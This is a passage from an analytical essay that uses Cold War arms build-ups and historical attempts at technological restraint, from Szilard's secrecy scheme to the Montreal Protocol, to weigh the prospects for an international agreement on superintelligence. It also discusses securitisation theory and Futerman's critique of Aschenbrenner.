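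President Eisenhower's staff took up the idea as Operation Candor and spent months on drafts of a speech, many of them extremely grim. In December 1953 Eisenhower delivered the final version, "Atoms for Peace". He described how far American weapons had advanced since 1945 and offered to share nuclear material for peaceful purposes. His defence policy meanwhile relied more heavily on nuclear weapons because they cost less than soldiers. The American stockpile rose from a little over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, close to the number Oppenheimer had used to show that building more was futile.

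Eisenhower lost control of the Gaither report of November 1957. He had wanted a second opinion on how to detect a Soviet attack and protect civilians from it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The panel, with Nitze again among the drafters, finished a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, largely on missiles and fallout shelters. The report was secret, but its substance soon leaked to the *Washington Post*, giving Eisenhower's opponents a powerful argument against him. Eisenhower understood the nuclear balance better than many of these critics, partly because American U-2 spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union, but he could not cite that evidence publicly without revealing the flights.

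### The missile gap

The argument that followed was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory in about half an hour. In late 1957 the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 of them in 1960, and the CIA forecast 100. The two kept disagreeing as their forecasts fell. An official estimate adopted in February 1960 still predicted 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. According to a history released by the U.S. Defense Department, a working group under an Army major reported two months later that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site.

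In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a secret estimate of August 1960 that the State Department later published, the US intelligence agencies acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing missiles. They also could not positively identify any launching site apart from the test ranges. They therefore based their estimates partly on what Soviet planners might want and what Soviet factories might be able to produce. The head of Army intelligence objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that the failure to find missiles was a reason to think there were few. He argued that setting this evidence aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

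The forecasts made in 1960 appear in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In September 1961, with much better evidence from reconnaissance, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961):

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
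| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Agreed estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Even the lowest of these was too high for 1961. The true number was four, according to the space historian Dwayne Day in *Of myths and missiles*. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, and by late 1960 it also had two submarines on patrol with 16 missiles each, as Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported.

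Several people had reasons to believe or encourage the higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, which listeners easily mistook for forecasts of what it would build. The Air Force expected to operate most of the American missiles that would close the gap. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for president in 1960, said the Soviet Union would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war", and preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he heard from the Eisenhower administration. The Arms Control Association notes that experts who assess a threat often work for organisations that gain if others believe the worst. The same doubt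 applies to American estimates of China's progress in AI when they come from companies that want fewer rules or more government support.

The Soviet threat was real. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 operational launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Western Europe, and was expected to deploy many more ICBMs once a better model was ready. But Kennedy kept building missiles after he knew that the United States was ahead, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a US intelligence paper on the document archive The Black Vault. Soviet leaders had reasons besides the American build-up, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962, and would have built some of these launchers anyway. Still, each side had given the other ample reason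 for fear, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had the large missile force that Americans had imagined in 1960.

### Did strength keep the peace?

Defenders of mobilisation can accept most of these criticisms and still say that it worked. Winston Churchill hoped in 1955 that safety would prove to be "the sturdy child of terror", and so far it has. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other for four decades, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba among other places, without fighting a third world war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

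The reasoning behind deterrence is probably at least partly right. A government that expects to lose its cities whatever else happens has little to gain from attacking. American analysts concluded in 1960 that Soviet strategists thought of the ICBM mainly as a deterrent, or as a weapon to use if deterrence failed, and much less as a means of starting a war. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) again listed deterring the West among the purposes of the Soviet long-range forces. Either government could have credited its weapons designers with keeping the peace. Perutz tells of a Kremlin banquet in 1962 at which Khrushchev and Brezhnev thanked Sakharov for work that was "helping to prevent a new war".

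This is a good argument for having had some nuclear weapons once Stalin was going to get them. The General Advisory Committee accepted as much when it relied on the atomic stockpile for retaliation and asked for more fissile material. But it is a poor argument for the size of the arsenal that followed. Deterrence requires only enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back, and the United States had more than 31,000 in 1967. The superpowers might also have kept the peace without the bomb. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War, and the prospect of another one like it, would have been enough. Deterrence also makes each state safer by putting everyone else at risk. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads, and the threat had plausibly grown from one to particular countries into one to civilisation.

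Military strength may also have pushed the Soviet Union to negotiate. Ronald Reagan raised military spending sharply after 1981 and began placing new missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to scrap that whole class of missile. But Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived, and the talks succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He inherited an ailing economy and had his own reasons for wanting to spend less on arms. The build-up gave Reagan something to trade, but it would have been of little use with a Soviet leader who did not want a deal.

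Mobilisation also led to accidents and false alarms. The Bravo test of 1954 had a yield of about 15 megatons. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee from that year put it at 14, against an expected two to eight, and describe the fallout problems as very serious. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In November 1979 data from a training exercise entered the American warning system, and officers' screens showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. Larger forces on shorter notice made it more likely that such a mistake would start a war.

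The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of war had been 1% in each of the 77 years to 2026, the chance of avoiding it throughout would have been 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. Since a tenfold difference in yearly risk only doubles the chance of avoiding war, the outcome does little to show which figure is right. It is strong evidence against very high risks, however, because at 10% a year the chance of avoiding war would have been about one in 3,300.

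If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count deterrence as a failure. This matters less for the early Cold War, when arsenals were smaller and many people would have survived a war to record it. In either case, defending mobilisation requires a comparison with the risk the world would have run if the United States had built fewer weapons or built them later, which we cannot observe from the one history we have.

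## What restraint achieved and where it failed

Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep chain reactions secret before anyone knew how to start one. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that any such step would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to work out what happened when Szilard tried again in 1939.

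### Physicists and the chain reaction

A chain reaction is possible only if each uranium nucleus that splits releases enough neutrons to split others. In early 1939 nobody knew whether this happened. Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris were the only ones running experiments that could settle it. When Szilard first proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found about two neutrons for each fission. Szilard later wrote that he had little doubt "the world was headed for grief" (quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*).

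Fermi thought it wrong to hold back results, but agreed to do so if most of his colleagues wanted it. At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

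Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945, attributes this to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several reasons. The French had read a news release about the Washington group's work and wrongly thought it gave away the main result. They believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with no standing at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies of papers to reach Germany anyway.

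On 22 April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks Leo Szilard's scheme to keep such results secret had come "within an inch of success". That probably overstates its chances. German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could eventually have counted the neutrons themselves, though secrecy might have delayed them by some months.

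A similar scheme worked a year later. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. German troops were then overrunning France, and within a few weeks Breit had stopped journals from publishing sensitive American work on fission, without any government involvement.

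Physicists had already held back some important papers that spring. One, by Louis Turner at Princeton, in effect described how to make plutonium. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use ordinary graphite. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the finding, but he gave way. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart believes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later historians are less sure, because at least one German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials still preferred heavy water, partly due to the cost of making graphite pure enough.

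Gaps left by secrecy could themselves reveal information. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found nothing by the leading American physicists, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject. After the war, General Groves cut a reference to an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors from the second edition of Smyth's history, and Soviet readers noticed the cut when they compared the editions.

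Breit succeeded because the war had changed people's minds, he could work through a few journal editors, and he had the official standing that Szilard had lacked. But he restrained only publication. American physicists carried on working, and their secrecy protected what became the Manhattan Project.

### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Some would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and others would have given them genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own with a monkey virus, because the bacterium he planned to use lives in the human gut and might have carried the virus's genes out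 of the laboratory. The scientists made their request before anyone had been harmed and without knowing how large the danger was.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end it. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk. Simple experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made these recommendations conditions for its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than biologists had feared.

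Scientists gave up little by pausing. The pause covered only some uses of the technique, and everyone expected it to be short. The field was small, hardly any companies stood to lose money yet, and a biologist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. Leading AI companies have far more at stake, and no public agency pays for their work. The organisers at Asilomar also kept biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop them using genetic engineering.

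### The offer of international control

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He was presenting the most ambitious plan for restraint that any great power has put forward as official policy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the plan and its failure for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

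Most of the plan came from a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had completed in March, with Oppenheimer leading its expert advisers. The advisers did not think inspection would be enough. If countries could lawfully run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, an inspector would have to work out what each government meant to do with the material. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work. A national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever the government's intentions, which would make cheating much easier to recognise.

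The authority would also have spread its plants among different countries, so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would start far ahead. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have depended on this kind of openness and warning rather than on immediate punishment. Countries would have received "denatured" uranium and plutonium for power stations. The advisers believed that denaturing would make the material useless for bombs, but no process that does this exists.

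Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed it in ways that Moscow was bound to dislike. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He returned mining and refining to private companies under licence. He also put a survey of Soviet uranium early in the process, while the United States would keep making bombs and hand them over only at the end. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

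Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the United States, the only country with any, would disarm first. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviets expected anyone to accept the proposal.

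Baruch made the veto the centre of the dispute, although Acheson and Wallace both thought it hardly mattered. A country caught building bombs would face the threat of war however the UN voted. The order in which the two sides would make concessions was far more important. Under Baruch's timetable, the United States could have inspected Soviet resources and then pulled out with its own bombs intact. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone had checked the Soviet Union. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only advise the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the plan had no chance of being adopted.

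Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors, who might have found targets for an American attack. Many American officials wanted to keep what some called "the winning weapon". They expected their monopoly to last for years because they thought Soviet industry was too primitive to copy the bomb. A year before the first Soviet test, Groves described the contrast between the two countries' industries as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have helped, though the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equally strong.

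Even so, ideas that would have seemed absurd a year earlier became American policy within ten months of Hiroshima, with support from hard-headed officials as well as idealists. But that support was shallow, and some supporters cared mostly about blaming Moscow for the failure. After the talks collapsed, several well-known Americans proposed attacking Soviet atomic plants instead. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, known mainly from American sources. It is a poor guide to whether rivals can ever agree, but better evidence of what happens when the leading country asks the one behind to reveal itself while keeping its own lead. The United States could easily repeat that mistake in an offer to China over AI.

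### Treaties between armed rivals

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study issued after Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on strategic arms in 1972, presented the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. By then negotiators had dropped nearly everything Baruch had asked for. They no longer proposed international ownership or automatic punishment, and neither side had to disarm first.

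The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev the previous October, and parents worried about radioactive strontium from fallout in their children's milk. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the treaty left out underground tests. Aircraft and ground stations could detect tests in the other three places from outside a country's borders, much as Fermi and Rabi had expected to detect a hydrogen bomb. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out most of their tests after signing it. France and China did not sign,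 and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has helped limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, with a vague duty to negotiate disarmament, while the other members accepted inspections and received help with nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq pursued a secret programme while a member. American protection and pressure also helped keep West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan from building a bomb. No outside power could protect or pressure the United States and China in the same way over AI.

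The superpowers agreed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 because each expected the other to respond to better missile defences by building more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, which they cut to one in 1974. The Americans finished theirs in 1975 and shut it within months because it could not have stopped a large attack, so they gave up little by accepting the limit. Each side could observe the other's radars and launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Americans used theirs to find a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

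Its companion, the first SALT agreement, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes that the SALT treaties "did not fully succeed in reducing existing nuclear arsenals" but credits them with preparing the way for later cuts. This understates the failure, because the world's nuclear arsenal grew by more than half between 1972 and the mid-1980s. Limiting launchers, which were easiest to count, pushed the competition towards warheads, and Kaplan fears that a cap on loss would similarly push competition in AI towards something else.

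Real cuts began with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and keep watch outside a missile factory. The 1991 START treaty then reduced long-range forces. That autumn, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Both countries had warheads to spare and the Cold War was ending, so it is hard to say how much the treaties achieved by themselves. They at least made the cuts orderly and let each side check that the other was making them.

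The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen by more than four-fifths, from a mid-1980s peak of more than 70,000 (L'Orient Today, *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026) to 12,187 at the start of 2026. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that about 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that published the estimate, points out that the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. It expects new warheads soon to outnumber the ones being dismantled.

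New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked about a successor. In August, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits, and the US Secretary of State wanted a new agreement that included China.

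Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a resumed dialogue on arms control, according to Lenta.ru. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) identified a possible opening in Xi's statement, which left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that Beijing wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up, and called that "a hard thing".

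### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers told him that germs were slow and unpredictable and might infect friendly troops, and that the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, added that biological weapons were cheap, so the more the United States developed them, the more it would help poorer countries acquire a means of mass killing they could not otherwise afford.

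The decision made possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. Western governments accepted this because they had already decided they did not need the weapons.

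The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drugs enterprise, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Meselson himself found the official story plausible until he went to the city in 1992, when his team showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior scientist had defected to Britain with an account of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

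Nixon's example had not reassured Moscow. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme. Sakharov said Stalin would have viewed American restraint over the hydrogen bomb in a similar way. Renunciation still did the United States little harm, since Soviet biological weapons gave Moscow no visible advantage over a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. The danger to everybody else was much larger, because a smallpox weapon could have started an epidemic that no government could contain. The convention's members had no way to find out that the Soviet Union had made one.

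A country would find it harder to give up superintelligence alone. Nixon gave up a weapon he thought inferior to ones he already had, whereas a country that renounced superintelligence might have nothing comparable to deter a rival that built it.

### Phasing out a product

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their consumption by the end of the century. As evidence of the damage grew, they tightened it to a complete phase-out. Every country has since joined,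 and they have eliminated nearly all of the chemicals it covers.

Companies could give up CFCs because they expected to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it as limits became likely. A company that could make substitutes could even gain from a ban that applied equally to its competitors. The United States also had reason to act alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost about $21 billion and that, even if no other country joined, they would bring Americans well over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer cancer deaths.

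Poorer countries had less reason to pay for new refrigerators, so they received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund. The protocol also barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Otherwise, factories could have moved to a country that had not signed and supplied everyone else from there. Under this rule, each new member reduced the market open to outsiders, which gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

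Compliance with the ban on CFCs was fairly easy to check because scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

Aguirre proposes Tool AI as a similar substitute, a useful product that AI companies could sell instead of superintelligence. Limiting access to advanced chips could press countries to join an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rule did. But refrigerators work about as well with another gas, while some of what generals and investors hope to get from superintelligence depends on the abilities that make it dangerous. Countries may also see superintelligence as a weapon, and the protocol didn't require them to give up any weapons.

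### Comparing the cases

| Case | Were rivals part of it? | Military value as people saw it then | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding fission results, 1939 | No, the aim was to keep them from Germany | Doubtful to most physicists | Easy, through the journals | Failed when the French refused |
| Withholding fission results, 1940 | No | High once war had begun | Easy within the United States | Held, while work on the bomb went ahead |
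| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Competing laboratories, but not governments | Ignored in public | Hard, though the field was small | Held for about seven months |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, both would have had to join | Very high | Hard inside the Soviet Union | Never took effect |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, but not France or China | Moderate, as tests could move underground | Easy from outside | Held, with little effect on the arms race |
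| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, with a few important exceptions | Very high | Fair, with inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Yes | Low with the technology of the time | Easy by satellite | Held until the United States left in 2002 |
| Nuclear cuts, from 1987 | Yes | High, but both had a surplus | Good, with inspectors and satellites | Warheads down by more than four-fifths, but no limits since February 2026 |
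| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Yes | Low in Washington, high in Moscow | Very hard | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, eventually every country | None | Easy from air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |

None of the successes closely resembles an agreement not to build superintelligence. Such an agreement would have to hold between rivals who expected superintelligence to have enormous military value and could not easily check what was happening in each other's laboratories. The Baruch Plan comes closest, and it failed, but one side already had the weapon, a handicap that an early agreement on AI would not have. The nuclear treaties show that bitter rivals can keep limits on weapons they value, at least when each can see roughly what the other is doing and could survive the other cheating for a while.

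These are the cases people cite in arguments about restraint because they ended in a famous treaty or a famous failure, so they are not a random sample. The political scientist Nathan Sears drew on several of them for his work on threats to humanity. Technologies that governments quietly decided not to pursue leave historians much less to study. A treaty whose violations nobody discovered would count as a success, as the biological weapons ban seemed to many people for most of the 1980s. Several of the cases also involve the same two governments, so a change of leader in Moscow affected more than one case at once. It is also easier to call a weapon unimportant once a country has given it up. In the early 1970s, Nixon's advisers and the founders of Biopreparat came to opposite conclusions about the military value of the same germs.

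## Whether calling it a matter of national survival shuts out restraint

Governments have some freedom in deciding what threatens their country's survival, as the different American and Soviet views of germ weapons showed. Gideon Futerman, who also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, gives a simpler example in *Against Aschenbrenner*. If a country built a coal power station near its border and the smoke killed ten people a year on the other side, nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. But if the country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might well bomb the launch site, although the missile had done less harm.

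Critics think a decision to mobilise is hard to reverse. They fear that officials who see superintelligence as a matter of national survival will no longer consider leaving it unbuilt.

### How a danger becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security*. They argue that an issue becomes a security threat when someone presents it as a danger to survival and so wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, E-International Relations).

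The person making the claim needs some authority, such as that of a president, a general or a well-known scientist. The claim must name something to protect, which securitisation theory calls the "referent object", usually a state, though it can be a religion or a way of life. An audience must then accept the claim, and until it does, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". An audience that accepts the claim will tolerate measures it would normally reject, such as detention without trial. The theory treats the declaration as an act, like making a promise or naming a ship, because "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*).

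McMahon's campaign for the hydrogen bomb fits this pattern. As chairman of a congressional committee, he called for an all-out programme to protect the United States, and his most important audience was Truman. Nitze wrote NSC-68 mainly for senior officials, so a threat can shape policy before the public has heard of it.

Buzan and his colleagues argue that the facts alone do not settle which dangers a society treats as emergencies. They do not claim that such threats are imaginary; the Soviet Union really was building bombs. E-International Relations notes that they also see an emergency as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics. Anyone who uses their theory therefore starts out suspicious of emergencies, including justified ones.

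*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to AI and suggests why some claims succeed. People resist frightening claims about things they know from experience. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can check a warning about chatbots against that experience. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so people resist claims about it less. Politicians may therefore try to present commercial AI as part of this larger, more abstract danger. Trump's order renaming all AI "super intelligence" could have that effect.

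### Sears's ten cases

Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to claims made on behalf of something larger than a state, such as the free world or humanity. They call this macrosecuritisation. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they recall the usual explanation that most emergencies are national because states easily come to see each other as threats. On this account, a threat to everyone has no obvious audience because humanity has no parliament to persuade or army to send.

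The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears used this idea to ask why states do so little about dangers that could end civilisation or wipe out humanity. He had just finished his dissertation on the question when he died in a fire in March 2023, aged 35. In its abstract, reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the response to such dangers depends on the great powers because no world authority can act for humanity. Elsewhere he defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, and concluded that only the United States, Russia and China qualified.

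According to Sears, the leaders of these states hear two conflicting accounts of a danger. In one, it threatens everyone, and states should protect humanity together. In the other, a rival threatens the nation, which must protect itself. Leaders who accept the national account fear "the Other" more than the threat to humanity, and they fail to act on that threat. Which account they accept depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each account's advocates have at home, and what the leaders themselves believe about the threat.

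Sears looked at ten cases. Futerman lists four as at least partial successes: the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons, the protection of the ozone layer, and the response to nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight and ruining harvests worldwide). The other six are the international control of atomic energy, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI since 2014. Sears counts a case as a failure when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity and offers a way to survive, but states do not do enough "to reduce or neutralize the danger".

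Whether the biological weapons ban counts as a success may depend on when the case ends. Sears's case study covers 1968 to 1972, the year governments signed the convention. The ban looks like a success over that period, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to give up a whole class of weapon. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, questions this verdict in *Nathan Sears* (2023), because the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The ban can hardly have neutralised the danger if that programme followed it, so there is a good argument for calling the case a failure by Sears's own definition.

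Whether the ban succeeded also affects whether the case supports Sears's thesis. If it did, national calculation played a large part, since Nixon gave up weapons he thought the country did not need. If it failed, the Soviet side of the story fits the thesis well, because Soviet suspicion of the Americans survived Nixon's renunciation. Belfield also suggests the limits on missile defences as an example of great powers cooperating. That treaty, too, came from two rivals each thinking about its own security.

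### Futerman's reading of Aschenbrenner

Futerman applied Sears's argument to *Situational Awareness* soon after it appeared. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner sums up his position in three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We must not ...". Only the last could cover a danger to everyone.

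Word counts are a crude measure of Aschenbrenner's concerns. He seldom writes "humanity", but he takes loss of control seriously and wants a lead partly in order to deal with it. The counts are better evidence of whom he was trying to persuade. A busy official could easily finish the essay remembering only what it says about China.

Futerman has a stronger argument about what would happen if the essay succeeded. Aschenbrenner needs officials to believe in a national emergency so that the country builds a lead, and then needs the same officials to give up part of that lead for safety. Futerman replies that they would first have to stop believing that national survival depends on AI supremacy, which was the justification for building the lead. He also expects secrecy to sideline the people most likely to object, as it sidelined the atomic scientists who wanted international control.

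He adds that a state which considers AI supremacy essential will race "even if there is no real competitor". His examples are the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany had dropped out. This applies now because American officials describe a race to superintelligence that China may not have entered.

Futerman also rejects Aschenbrenner's claim to be merely forecasting. If AGI is so expensive that only a government in an emergency would pay for it, persuading people that there is an emergency helps to bring the Project about. Without the Project, he argues, AGI would take longer and states would lose less by pausing. This part of his case is weaker now that private companies, without a government project, have built AI systems that help to build their successors. Avoiding a national emergency would therefore delay AGI less than he hoped, though it might still make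 an agreement easier to reach.

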